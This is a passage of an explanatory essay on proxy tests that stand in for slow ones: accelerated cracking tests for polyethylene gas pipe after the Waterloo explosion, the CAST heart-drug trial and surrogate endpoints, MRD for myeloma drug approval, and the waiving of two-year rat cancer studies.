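In 1969 and 1970 Minnegasco began testing pipe from five suppliers who all used the same Union Carbide resin, the raw plastic that later failed at Waterloo. The company rejected the resin in March 1972, 22 years before the explosion, on the basis of a fairly short test. None of the samples could consistently survive 1,000 hours at 100 °F, and they also did worse at 73 °F than similar plastics the company already used.

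This is only one case, and it isn't entirely clear-cut. Union Carbide's laboratory notebooks show the resin generally passing the 1,000-hour test at 100 °F, though not by much, but they also show an early change from bursting to cracking. The test procedure recorded only the time at which each sample broke. Recording how it broke as well might have caught this change.

Union Carbide started selling the resin before it had as many results as the procedure required. It relied partly on tests of a similar black resin, and it had left some unfavorable results out of its application to PPI for that black resin. The company has argued that those results may have been invalid. Later tests of the resin used at Waterloo provided the rest of the required results and supported its rating, so the omissions probably don't explain why a poor material passed.

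The utility that laid the Waterloo pipe in 1971 had no formal program for testing products, and it bought the Century-brand pipe on attractive commercial terms. Its successor, Midwest Gas, kept a leak database that recorded whether a pipe was plastic but not who made it. The company told NTSB it had assumed that all pipe meeting industry specifications would perform about the same.

In that database, plastic pipe as a whole looked about as reliable as other materials. The company also kept a database of failed parts that did list manufacturers, but it covered only some of the leaks. So after the explosion, Midwest Gas spent several months matching entries in the leak database to other records that showed who had made the pipe. It found that Century pipe had failed at a significantly higher rate than the rest. By 1997 the utility had replaced all the Century pipe it knew of.

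### Using heat to speed up the cracks

By the early 1980s the American industry had realized that testing pipe at higher temperatures brings on failures that would otherwise appear much later. To convert the time in a hot test to time in ordinary use, engineers often start from the Arrhenius relation, which describes how heat speeds up a simple chemical reaction:

rate ∝ exp(−E / RT)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15) and R is the gas constant, 0.008314 kJ per mole per kelvin. E is the activation energy, in kJ per mole, and it determines how strongly the reaction responds to heat. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate in use gives the acceleration factor:

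acceleration factor = exp[(E / R) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Suppose a pipe survives 1,000 hours at 80 °C and will operate at 20 °C. If the activation energy is 90 kJ/mol, the acceleration factor is about 530, so the test corresponds to 530,000 hours, or about 60 years. If the activation energy is 70 kJ/mol, the factor is about 131, and the same test corresponds to about 15 years. Lowering the activation energy by 22% reduces the predicted life by three-quarters.

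Engineers rarely know the activation energy precisely. In an example from Escobar and Meeker, experience with an adhesive-bonded electrical part suggested a value between about 39 and 58 kJ/mol. Over that range, heating the part from 50 °C to 120 °C might speed up its ageing by anywhere from 13 to 46 times. The relation is also only an approximation for most products, because their materials break down in several steps, and engineers hope that one slow step controls the rest. Both factors in the pipe example are far above the tenfold speed-up that the engineer Evans called reasonable.

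Heat can also hide a failure, as high stress did in the burst test. In *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, Meeker and Escobar (1998) warned that predicting a product's life in normal use from harsher tests has "many dangerous pitfalls". In a later review, Escobar and Meeker describe this specific pitfall, explaining that two failure mechanisms may speed up at different rates and that an analysis that ignores this can be seriously wrong.

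Suppose a product can fail in two ways, and at 80 °C the first takes 1,000 hours and the second takes 3,000. A test at that temperature shows only the first. If the first has an activation energy of 90 kJ/mol, it will take about 60 years at 20 °C. If the second has an activation energy of 40 kJ/mol, cooling slows it by a factor of only 16, so it will take about five and a half years. The product would then fail in service in a way the test never showed. Engineers who age tires in hot ovens face the same problem.

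### Checking the straight line with hot tests

PPI fixed the rating method by using hot tests to check the extrapolation. The maker still runs the burst tests at 73 °F and draws the line, but it also tests the pipe at higher temperatures, where the downturn comes sooner. From those results it calculates when the downturn would come at 73 °F. If that's before 100,000 hours, the material doesn't get a rating.

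From January 1986, PPI removed materials that failed this requirement from its list, and ASTM added the requirement to D2837 in 1988. The maker only has to show that cracking will not take over before a certain date, not predict how long the pipe will last. An error in the conversion therefore matters only if it moves the estimated downturn across that date.

Testing at a higher temperature was not enough by itself. In 1984 ASTM's gas pipe standard began to recommend a strength rating at 140 °F (60 °C), which became mandatory in 1988. But makers still calculated that rating by extending a straight line from 10,000 hours to 100,000, which assumed that no downturn would come. PPI announced in 1997 that it would close this gap from January 1999.

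The main requirement also covers only the first 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and the Waterloo pipe lasted more than twice that long. A material whose strength turns down in year 12 would still pass. By 1998 PPI had endorsed a proposal requiring gas pipe to show no downturn at 73 °F for 50 years.

### Starting the crack on purpose

The notched-specimen test causes slow cracking much more directly. ASTM's *Notch Tensile Test to Measure the Resistance to Slow Crack Growth* (2024) describes the procedure, which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania developed. A technician molds the resin into a thick plaque, cuts out a specimen and slowly presses a razor blade into it. The main notch is 3.5 mm deep in a specimen 10 mm thick.

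The technician then hangs a constant load on the specimen at 80 °C and times how long it takes to break. The standard stress is 2.4 megapascals, or about 350 psi, which is low enough that polyethylene will generally crack instead of stretching. The crack starts at the sharp notch, and the heat makes it grow faster.

The technician must also check that the break is brittle, though some stretching is acceptable in the last strip of plastic opposite the notch. A mostly ductile break may mean that the test was too hot or the load too high. The old burst procedure had no such check, so results from two mechanisms could end up on one line.

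After the Waterloo explosion, a laboratory ran this notched test on two specimens of the failed pipe. They lasted 0.6 and 0.7 hours, although the resin had received its rating after tests lasting more than a year. In a related test, which measures how long compressed rings of pipe resist cracking, ten samples lasted 1.5 hours on average. According to the NTSB, times this short are associated with materials that have poor records and leak often at points of concentrated stress.

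The test is better for ranking resins, or for rejecting those that fall below a minimum time, than for predicting how long a pipe will last. Product specifications and codes set those minimums, and the test method has no pass mark. Converting 0.6 or 0.7 hours at 80 °C to 20 °C with an activation energy of 90 kJ/mol gives about two weeks, yet the Waterloo pipe lasted 23 years. The Arrhenius factor corrects only for temperature, but the test specimen also starts with a deep razor cut, which the pipe in the ground didn't have.

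Results also vary between laboratories. When seven laboratories tested three resins, the standard deviation was 16% within a laboratory and 26% between laboratories. This variation hardly matters when one resin lasts a hundred times as long as another, but it could determine whether a resin close to the minimum passes.

The standard test is also limited because it uses molded plaques instead of finished pipe. The outside of a new pipe cools before the inside, which usually leaves stresses locked in the wall, and these can contribute to cracking. A plaque that cools slowly in a mold won't reproduce them. No test of the resin can show whether the crew will pack the soil firmly under the pipe.

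### How well the newer tests match the field

The best evidence NTSB describes is a 1985 paper by S. A. Mruk, who also wrote the 1963 paper on the downturn. He used hot tests to see whether six polyethylene materials would stay on the straight line to 100,000 hours, and compared the results with the materials' service records. The materials that stayed on the line had "known good" records of up to 20 years. He described the others' records as poor or questionable.

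Perfect agreement across six materials is encouraging, but six is a very small sample. Even if all six had passed the hot test and done well in the ground, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of false passes would be 39%. The service records were also already known, and Mruk grouped them into broad categories instead of giving leak rates.

ASTM (2024) cites a PPI study with a similar result. Materials with a projected downturn before 100,000 hours had more problems in long-term service than those with a later one. The two studies may cover some of the same materials, so they shouldn't count as fully independent.

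The evidence for the notched test is mostly that bad materials break quickly, so a short failure time is a good reason to reject a resin. To judge how good a reason a long failure time is to accept one, we would also need to know how often resins that lasted a long time in the test later cracked in the ground, which is much harder to find out.

Several gas companies said in the 1998 investigation that they knew of no slow cracks in their modern polyethylene pipe. This fits experts' view that the material had improved greatly since the early 1970s. But the newest pipe had been underground for only a few years, and the Waterloo pipe would also have had no known slow cracks at that age.

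The agency found that the federal accident data were too limited to judge how plastic pipe performs over the long term. Only four major gas companies told it that they had enough data to estimate how common slow cracking was. One of them had at least 77 such failures in 1996. The Gas Research Institute had tested many older pipes, but it published the results under code names, so a gas company couldn't look up the brand it had in the ground.

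The stricter tests also did not make pipe that was already buried any safer. After the investigation, the federal pipeline regulator, the Research and Special Programs Administration (RSPA), warned gas companies about this older pipe in *Potential Failures Due to Brittle-Like Cracking of Older Plastic Pipe*. In a separate notice, RSPA told companies with Century pipe to check it for leaks more often and to replace any that a crew might have installed or repaired badly.

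## Heart-rhythm drugs: a quick measurement in place of survival

The burst test for gas pipe missed slow cracking because it sped up a different failure. In the 1980s, heart doctors had a proxy that looked much sounder, a measurement that predicted which patients would die after a heart attack. They prescribed drugs that improved this measurement, but at least two of those drugs turned out to kill patients.

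After a heart attack, the scarred heart often produces extra beats that start in its lower chambers, the ventricles. Many patients don't notice them, but *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) calls them a risk factor for sudden death and says that doctors often treated them with drugs. Sudden death after a heart attack usually happens when the ventricles fall into a very fast or chaotic rhythm and stop pumping blood. An extra beat can set off such a rhythm, so it seemed reasonable that removing the extra beats would prevent some deaths.

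Counting extra beats is also quick. A patient wears a portable monitor before and after starting the drug. The slow test is a randomized trial that counts deaths, which needs far more patients because most survive. In 1982 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government research agency, began a pilot study that compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of a registry record, the pilot was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected deaths. If each group had about 100 patients, a drug that doubled the death rate from 4% to 8% would have caused about four extra deaths, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

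### The arrhythmia trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 and was large enough to use deaths as its outcome. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), patients had to have had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and to show at least six extra heartbeats an hour on a monitor. The researchers excluded anyone whose abnormal rhythm caused fainting, so the participants had mild symptoms or none.

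Each patient first took a drug openly, to see whether it suppressed their abnormal heartbeats. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*, it had to remove 80% to 90% of them. The researchers randomized only patients who met this threshold, to either the drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore passed the proxy test, so a failure to suppress abnormal beats could not explain a bad result.

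In 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them had died. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months: 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs, against 26 among 743 on placebo. They break down like this:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
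|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs increased deaths from abnormal rhythms, which they were supposed to prevent. Pratt and Moye's *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* gives a preliminary figure of a 3.6-fold increase in those deaths. People still quote that figure, but the final counts work out to about 2.6-fold.

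Fainting, new heart attacks, heart failure and nonfatal rhythm disturbances were about as common on placebo as on the drugs, so a trial that tracked only these nonfatal problems would not have detected the drugs' harm.

The researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine, and changed the entry rules to find patients at higher risk of serious rhythm problems. They now enrolled people 4 to 90 days after a heart attack, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that they stopped this second trial too, because deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests were more common on moricizine.

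### How a drug can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome

Extra beats served as a surrogate endpoint for death. A drug can improve a surrogate and still do harm, as this invented example shows. Of 1,000 untreated patients, 800 have frequent extra beats and 10% of them die, while the other 200 have few and 4% of them die. A drug then moves 600 patients from the first group to the second.

| | Deaths with frequent extra beats | Deaths with few extra beats | All deaths |
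|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 80 of 800 (10%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 88 |
| Drug, if it only removes beats | 20 of 200 (10%) | 32 of 800 (4%) | 52 |
| Drug, if it also adds 6 points of risk | 32 of 200 (16%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 112 |

A doctor who looks only at the extra beats expects deaths to fall from 88 to 52 per 1,000. If the drug also raises everyone's risk of death by six percentage points, deaths rise to 112 per 1,000. Patients with few extra beats still do better than patients with many, whether or not they take the drug. Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet a drug improves the surrogate and worsens the outcome. In this example, it happens whenever the added risk is more than 3.6 points, because suppressing the beats saves at most 36 lives per 1,000.

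In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that would rule this out. A surrogate is valid for a treatment if testing for an effect on the surrogate is also a valid way to test for an effect on the true outcome. In practice, the surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it also has to capture the treatment's whole effect on it. For deaths and extra beats, the second requirement is:

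P(death | extra beats, drug) = P(death | extra beats)

Once we know how many extra beats a patient has, knowing whether the patient took the drug shouldn't change the estimated risk of death. The harmful drug in the table doesn't meet this condition, because patients with few extra beats have a 10% risk of death with the drug and 4% without it.

Almost nothing can meet Prentice's criterion. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration told a public hearing that statisticians generally consider it too strict (FDA, 2024, transcript). Researchers would have to show that the drug has no remaining effect once they account for the surrogate, but a small trial may fail to detect a remaining effect that exists. Accounting for the surrogate also means the comparison is no longer randomized, because patients whose extra beats disappear on a drug may have had healthier hearts to begin with.

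In 1996, the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described how a drug's effects can bypass a surrogate. Sometimes the surrogate is only a sign of the disease. Extra heartbeats, for example, may partly be a sign of a badly scarred heart, and suppressing them doesn't repair the scar. Sometimes the disease harms people in several ways and the surrogate reflects only one of them. A drug can also help in a way the surrogate misses, which makes a good drug look useless, or have effects unrelated to the disease process.

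That last possibility probably fits the heart drugs best. Encainide and flecainide block sodium channels, which carry the electrical signal through heart muscle. Blocking them slows the signal, which can suppress extra beats, but in a scarred heart it can also let the signal circle back and start a dangerous rhythm. In 1991 the researchers still said the cause of the extra deaths was unknown. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that doctors have since attributed the deaths to scarring and to areas of heart muscle still short of blood.

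The same review argues that doctors then applied the result too widely. Only 19% of the patients had had blocked arteries opened with a catheter, and 19% had had bypass surgery, so their hearts were probably in worse condition than those of patients today. Guidelines nevertheless extended the warning to related drugs and to other kinds of structural heart disease. This was safer than making the warning too narrow, but there were no data on either the related drugs or the other diseases.

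### Comparing many trials instead of many patients

The evidence for treating extra beats was *patient-level evidence*, which shows that patients who do better on the surrogate tend to have better outcomes. A doctor can use it to estimate how a particular patient will do. To predict whether a drug that improves the surrogate will also improve the outcome, researchers need *trial-level evidence* from many randomized trials that measured both.

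Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and their colleagues developed the usual way to measure this in 2000. Each trial contributes two numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate, *a*, and its effect on the true outcome, *b*. Plotting one point per trial and fitting a line gives:

*b* = *c* + *d* × *a* + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in *b* that the line accounts for. It is 1 if the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly and 0 if it gives no information. Calculating it requires many trials (or, for a chatbot, many past updates) with both effects measured.

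A collection of 10,000 patients is a large sample for patient-level purposes, but if they come from eight trials, the line has only eight points. By the usual significance test, eight points with no true relationship produce an R² of 0.5 or more about one time in twenty. Four such points produce an R² of 0.9 or more equally often.

A high R² isn't sufficient either, because it measures only how close the points are to the line. If every drug in a class carries the same extra risk of death, the points can lie close to a line that predicts harm for any drug with a small effect on the surrogate. So researchers also calculate the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would let them predict a real effect on the outcome. They draw a margin of error around the line's predictions and find where the margin no longer includes zero. With fewer trials or more scattered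 results, the margin is wider and the threshold is higher.

### Residual cancer cells in myeloma

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, a kind of white blood cell, in the bone marrow. It has no established cure and killed about 12,500 Americans in 2023. Treatment has improved so much that trials of slow outcomes now take even longer. At the FDA hearing in April 2024, the myeloma specialist Ola Landgren said that a trial in newly diagnosed patients may now need more than eight years after enrollment to show an effect on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer worsens or the patient dies. Another doctor described a trial that began in 2007 and had no results until 2017, when practice had already changed.

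The existing proxy was also becoming less useful. The FDA had often granted early approval based on the share of patients whose cancer shrank by at least half. With modern combinations, that share can exceed 90% in both groups of a trial, so a better drug can raise it only slightly. In the MAIA trial, 93% of patients given three drugs responded, compared with 81% of those given two.

The proposed replacement was a test for *minimal residual disease*, or MRD. Usually 9 or 12 months into treatment, a laboratory examines the patient's bone marrow with a method that can find one cancer cell among 100,000 normal ones. A patient with no detectable cancer at that level is MRD-negative. In MAIA, 24% of patients on three drugs were MRD-negative, compared with about 7% of those on two. Later results showed that the patients on three drugs also lived longer.

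Two research groups, one led from the University of Miami and the other an international team called I2TEAMM, spent years collecting individual patients' records from drug trials. Both found very strong patient-level evidence. In the Miami analysis of 4,907 newly diagnosed patients, those who were MRD-negative had 4.7 times the others' odds of remaining alive without progression past any given time. The group's statistician explained that an odds ratio of 6 is the difference between a 75% and a 33% chance of getting past four years.

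The Miami group's trial-level evidence came from eight comparisons. The R² for progression-free survival was between 0.67 and 0.84, depending on the method, but for overall survival it was only 0.21 to 0.33. Patients whose cancer returns go on to other treatments, sometimes including the drug being tested, which makes any effect on how long they live harder to detect. That may explain the low R² for overall survival, but the evidence that MRD predicts longer life is still missing.

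I2TEAMM originally set out to validate MRD as a surrogate. After seeing how much data was available, it lowered its aim to showing that MRD was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, with patient-level evidence as the main support.

The FDA then combined data from both groups, which gave it 25 comparisons and 11,019 patients. The patient-level odds ratios ranged from 2.8 to 7.7. The trial-level results were much weaker:

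| Patients | Comparisons | Trial-level link to progression-free survival | Trial-level link to overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly diagnosed, eligible for a transplant | 14 | Weak or none | Weak to moderate |
| Newly diagnosed, not eligible | 7 | Moderate to strong | Weak to moderate |
| Cancer returned or resisted treatment | 4 | Weak or none | Weak to moderate |

The best result comes from seven comparisons, and the larger set of fourteen didn't reproduce it. FDA staff concluded that MRD was not a validated surrogate. They added that very few measurements in cancer research are validated surrogates, and that most of those already used for early approval have weak trial-level evidence or none.

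The surrogate threshold effects were also high. The lowest was an odds ratio of 2.12. If 25% of patients in the control group become MRD-negative, 41% of those on the new drug would have to do so before researchers could predict any benefit in progression-free survival. The highest, for another combination of outcome and patients, was 12.3, which would require about 80%. For patients whose cancer had returned, the FDA had too few trials to calculate a threshold.

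MRD is still a better proxy than extra beats were, because it measures how much of the cancer is left, and the cancer is what usually kills the patient. But it doesn't measure what else the drug does. In the BELLINI trial, researchers added a drug called venetoclax to a standard treatment for myeloma, the disease for which the FDA was considering MRD. More patients became MRD-negative and progression-free survival improved, but, as in the arrhythmia trial, the patients on the drug had a higher risk of death.

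### The argument for not waiting

Jenny Ahlstrom, who founded the patients' organization HealthTree, had been living with myeloma for 14 years when she spoke at the hearing. She had already used one of the newest treatments and said she didn't have another ten years to wait for the results of a single trial. She described herself as "playing beat the clock". By her figures, many patients now live 10 to 15 years, but 40% still die within five.

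A slow test can harm these patients in a way it doesn't with mattresses or gas pipe, because they are already dying of the disease while they wait for the result. Landgren said that up to 35% of patients never reach their next round of treatment. Kenneth Anderson, a myeloma doctor at Harvard, estimated that early approvals had brought patients drugs about two and a half years sooner. He counted only drugs that later earned full approval, so his estimate leaves out any patients who took a drug that later proved useless or harmful.

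Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, argued against the change. In one recent trial, 90% of newly diagnosed patients were alive after four years, and they had many approved drugs to choose from, so he didn't think they needed faster approvals. He worried more about harms that take years to appear. Doctors first treated myeloma with CAR-T therapy, which uses the patient's own modified immune cells, in 2014, but nobody reported until 2021 that it could cause Parkinson's-like symptoms. A test at 9 or 12 months can't detect such late harms, which matter a great deal to someone who might otherwise live for 15 years.

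Prasad's argument is strongest for newly diagnosed patients, who have good options and a long time to suffer side effects. Ahlstrom's is strongest for patients whose cancer keeps returning, but that group has the least trial-level evidence, with only four comparisons.

### Early approval with the slow test still running

The FDA asked the advisory committee whether the evidence supported using MRD for *accelerated approval*, not whether MRD could replace survival. Accelerated approval allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market based on an early measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The committee voted 12 to 0 in favor. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), the committee relied on the patient-level data and the biological plausibility of the link, though some members worried that trials using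 MRD might miss part of a drug's toxicity.

One member said MRD "does fall short of true surrogacy", as Oncology Nursing News' *FDA's ODAC Supports MRD as an End Point for Approval* reported, but noted that this wasn't the question. The member also warned that accepting MRD would change drug developers' incentives. FDA staff had raised a similar concern, that companies might use overly toxic treatments to get ever deeper responses. If they do, the record from older drugs will become a worse guide to the new ones.

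In 2025, drug makers could rely on the committee's vote and the FDA's general 2020 guidance on residual disease in blood cancers. The agency released draft guidance specific to myeloma on January 20, 2026, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance for Use of MRD and CR* (2026). AJMC's *MRD Moves to Center Stage in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) still described it as a draft in May. Craven reported in *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance* (2026) that some commenters wanted the FDA to consider extending it to other blood cancers.

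FDA's draft *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) accepts MRD for accelerated approval, but finds too little data to use it for maintenance treatment or for smoldering myeloma, an early stage without symptoms. It also states that nobody knows whether the pooled results apply to CAR-T therapies, because the analyses didn't include any.

Companies must generally still show that the drug helps patients live longer or delays progression, and the trial to show this should normally be under way before the early approval. This trial is needed because the MRD evidence has two large gaps. The trial-level link between MRD and survival is weak, so a drug that clears cancer cells may not extend life, and a result at 9 or 12 months can't reveal harms that take longer to develop. A confirmatory trial can detect either problem if it runs long enough. Since December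 2022, the FDA has had a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the later trial fails to confirm its benefit. The Hospitalist reported that committee members were counting on this follow-up.

Using MRD as a proxy lets patients get the drug earlier while the slow test continues. Some of them will take a drug that the FDA later withdraws, but others will get a good drug years sooner. By contrast, doctors were prescribing heart-rhythm drugs because they reduced extra heartbeats, before anyone had finished a trial large enough to count deaths.

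The FDA prefers randomized trials for this purpose, and it allows a company to use a single trial for both stages. The MRD results support the early approval, and the same patients later provide the results on progression and survival. The draft recommends finishing enrollment before anyone analyzes the MRD results. If patients in the control group learned that the new drug was doing better, they might drop out, which could ruin the survival comparison.

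## The two-year rat cancer study and the evidence for waiving it

The FDA lets patients have a promising myeloma drug while the slow trial continues. Regulators have gone further with the two-year safety study that looks for cancer in rats, and now let companies skip it for some new drugs. Before agreeing to this, regulators and drug companies spent several years predicting the results of unfinished rat studies, and then checked how often they were right.

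A drug can take many years to cause a cancer, so a clinical trial usually ends too soon to reveal it. Companies look for tumors in animals before they sell a drug that patients will take for six months or more in total. The rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common testing standards. Its 1997 guideline, S1B, calls for one long study in rodents, usually rats, and a second, usually in mice. In the United States, companies have mostly met the requirement with a two-year rat study and a six-month study in genetically altered mice, according to *Rationale and Roadmap for Developing Panels of Hotspot Cancer Driver Gene Mutations*.

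The rat study uses 500 to 700 animals, according to *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* by Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues (2024), industry scientists who helped write the newer rules. A company usually books the laboratory at least a year ahead, and the rats then receive the drug for two years. Pathologists examine more than 40 tissues from each animal, or at least 20,000 in total, which can take another year or longer. The whole process, including planning, can take four years.

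The proxy is evidence that the company mostly has already. It includes a six-month rat study, tests for genetic damage and whatever scientists know about how the drug works.

### How far to trust the rats

The two-year study is itself a proxy, because it uses rats to assess cancer risk in people, and rats are an imperfect guide. Many rats get tumors without any drug. In eight studies of one common strain, 33.9% of untreated males and 54.6% of untreated females had a benign tumor of the pituitary gland, according to *Historical control data of neoplastic lesions in the Wistar Hannover Rat* (2013). If a drug causes a few more of these tumors, the increase is hard to distinguish from chance.

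Some drugs also cause tumors in rats in a way that doesn't seem to happen in people. Omeprazole and similar drugs for stomach acid raise levels of the hormone gastrin, which in rats makes certain cells in the stomach lining multiply and form tumors. Doctors who monitored patients on long-term treatment did not find the same changes. As Vahle and colleagues recount, these drugs first carried prominent warnings about rat tumors, and people now buy them without a prescription.

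Another of their examples is Forteo, a treatment for osteoporosis. In 1998 its maker, Eli Lilly, halted clinical trials because rats in the cancer study had developed bone tumors. Later work in monkeys suggested the danger was specific to rodents, whose skeletons keep growing throughout life. The US approved the drug in 2002, but only for women at high risk of fractures and only for 18 months of treatment. Regulators relaxed the limits in 2020, after studies of patients found no added risk of bone cancer.

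So a slow test can do harm through false alarms as well as delay. The rat study still has value, since some tumors appear at doses close to the human one and through mechanisms that could operate in people. But a proxy's result can differ from the rat result and still be correct for patients, which makes the proxy's errors harder to count.

### What a mutation test misses

The best-known quick test for cancer-causing chemicals uses bacteria and takes a few days. The bacteria can't make a nutrient they need because one of their genes is broken. A technician exposes them to the chemical and counts the colonies that grow anyway, which come from bacteria whose gene has mutated back to a working form. A chemical that causes mutations produces more colonies.

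Testing for DNA damage works as a precursor test because such damage often comes before cancer. But some drugs cause tumors without directly damaging DNA. A hormone can make a tissue keep growing, and chronic irritation can make it keep repairing itself. In both cases the cells divide more often, and each division is another chance for a copying error. Drugs that suppress the immune system can allow tumors that the body would otherwise have controlled, often ones caused by viruses.

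*Prediction of the Carcinogenic Potential of Human Pharmaceuticals* (van der Laan, Buitenhuis and colleagues, 2016) examined 289 drugs that did not damage genes. At least 96 of them still caused tumors in rats, and a test for genetic damage would not have predicted any of those tumors.

Shorter rat studies weren't enough by themselves either. Pathologists saw no tissue changes that looked like an early stage of cancer in rats given 239 of the 289 drugs, yet 96 of those drugs (40%) went on to cause tumors. Even if all 50 of the other drugs caused tumors, the tissue changes would have identified only 50 of 146 tumor-causing drugs, so the sensitivity was at most 34%. The specificity, the share of harmless drugs that the test correctly passes, was at least 74%.

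The bacterial test can also miss some kinds of genetic damage. One experimental obesity drug caused no mutations in bacteria but interfered with how dividing cells share out their chromosomes. Companies therefore run a set of genetic tests, and under ICH's guidelines the whole set is only one part of the evidence.

### Three warning signs in 182 older drugs

In 2011 industry researchers tried combining several signs. Sistare, Morton and colleagues (2011), in *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Experience with Decades of Rat Carcinogenicity Testing*, collected results for 182 drugs from 13 companies. They counted a drug as suspicious if it had any of three warning signs: worrying tissue changes in a long-term rat study (typically six months), evidence that it disturbed hormones, or a positive test for genetic damage. Their figures imply this table:

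| Two-year rat study | No warning signs | At least one warning sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors | 14 | 52 | 66 |
| No tumors | 62 | 54 | 116 |
| All drugs | 76 | 106 | 182 |

The combination caught 52 of the 66 drugs that caused tumors, a sensitivity of 79%. Its specificity was only 53%, because 54 of the 116 drugs that caused no tumors also had a warning sign. These false positives matter less than they would if regulators rejected drugs because of them, since a drug with a warning sign would go on to the two-year study.

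The false passes are more important. Of the 76 drugs with no warning signs, 14 (18%) caused tumors in rats, compared with 36% of all the drugs. Halving the risk is useful, but 18% would be far too high for a test of cancer in people. The case for a waiver therefore also depended on the claim that the tumors these 14 drugs caused were of doubtful relevance to people. That may well be true, given the history of omeprazole and Forteo. But the researchers judged this after seeing the results, when it's easy to find reasons to discount tumors that count against a waiver.

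The analysis also suggested that a waiver could make many studies unnecessary, since 76 of the 182 drugs (42%) had no warning signs. A regulators' consultation document published by the Government of Canada estimated that 30% to 40% of drugs might qualify. The review *3S* reported an estimate of 40% to 50% from several sets of past results.

### Predicting the results in advance

In August 2013 the regulators announced a study to test whether the idea would work on drugs whose results nobody knew yet. Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues (2024) reported the outcome in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*. They work for the US, EU, Japanese, Canadian and Swiss regulators who did the judging.

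A company that was running or planning a two-year rat study wrote up all its other evidence about the drug, predicted whether the rats would get tumors, and stated whether the study would add anything useful. Each regulator then reviewed the document separately, without knowing the drug's name or the company's. When the rat study finished, the regulators decided whether the drug had caused tumors before they looked back at the prediction.

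Companies sent in 49 drugs by the end of 2017. The regulators excluded one because its document contained early results from the rats, and three companies never supplied their final reports. That left 45:

| Regulators' rating | Drugs | Tumors in rats | Unclear | No tumors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to cause cancer in people | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncertain, so the rat study is needed | 18 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
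| Tumors likely in rats but not in people | 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Tumors unlikely in rats or people | 12 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| All | 45 | 13 | 8 | 24 |

The bottom two ratings would support a waiver on grounds of low risk. The companies had claimed one of them for 31 drugs. At least one regulator accepted the claim for 24 of these, and all the regulators accepted it for 12, or 27% of the 45. Those 12 waivers would have spared 6,000 to 8,400 rats. That 27% is well below the earlier estimates. It may not apply to drugs in general, because companies chose which drugs to submit and the regulators had particularly asked for ones that might not need the study.

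The regulators were unanimous on 28 of the 45 drugs. They usually agreed when the evidence was uncertain (15 of 18), but they split on half of the 24 possible waivers. In nearly all of these disputes at least two regulators took the more cautious side, so one unusually strict agency can't explain the disagreement. Often the company had left out information, such as how the body breaks the drug down or why an organ had grown.

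Predictions of no tumors were fairly accurate. Leaving out the unclear results, the odds that a drug caused tumors were 13 to 24 overall and 1 to 9, about a fifth as high, for drugs rated unlikely to cause any.

Predictions of tumors were often wrong. Only 4 of the 12 drugs in the third row clearly caused tumors, and some of those tumors were in organs nobody had predicted. For one insomnia drug, the regulators expected tumors of the liver and of one type of thyroid cell, but the rats instead developed leukemia and tumors of a different type of thyroid cell. The regulators didn't count this as an error about human risk, because the tumors appeared only at 66 to 72 times the exposure expected in patients.

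That is a reasonable argument, but it shows how hard it would be to prove this rating wrong with a rat study. Finding the predicted tumors didn't count against the rating, because the regulators had expected them, and finding none was an even better result. An unexpected tumor counted against the rating only if it might matter to people, and the regulators decided whether it did after seeing the tumor.

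### The drug that everyone got wrong

In one clear error, a company developing a drug for diseases of the heart muscle and abnormal heart rhythms predicted that the drug would cause no tumors in rats or people. Every regulator that reviewed the drug agreed. In the two-year study, rats developed cancer of the uterus at only about twice the exposure expected in patients.

In the six-month study, rats given the same doses that later caused cancer had uteruses that were much heavier than normal, had abnormal contents, and looked dilated under the microscope. Neither the company nor the regulators recognized these changes as a warning sign of a hormonal effect.

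If we count only this drug as a mistake, the regulators were wrong about one of the 12 drugs (8%) for which they would have unanimously waived the rat study. With so few drugs, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 34%.

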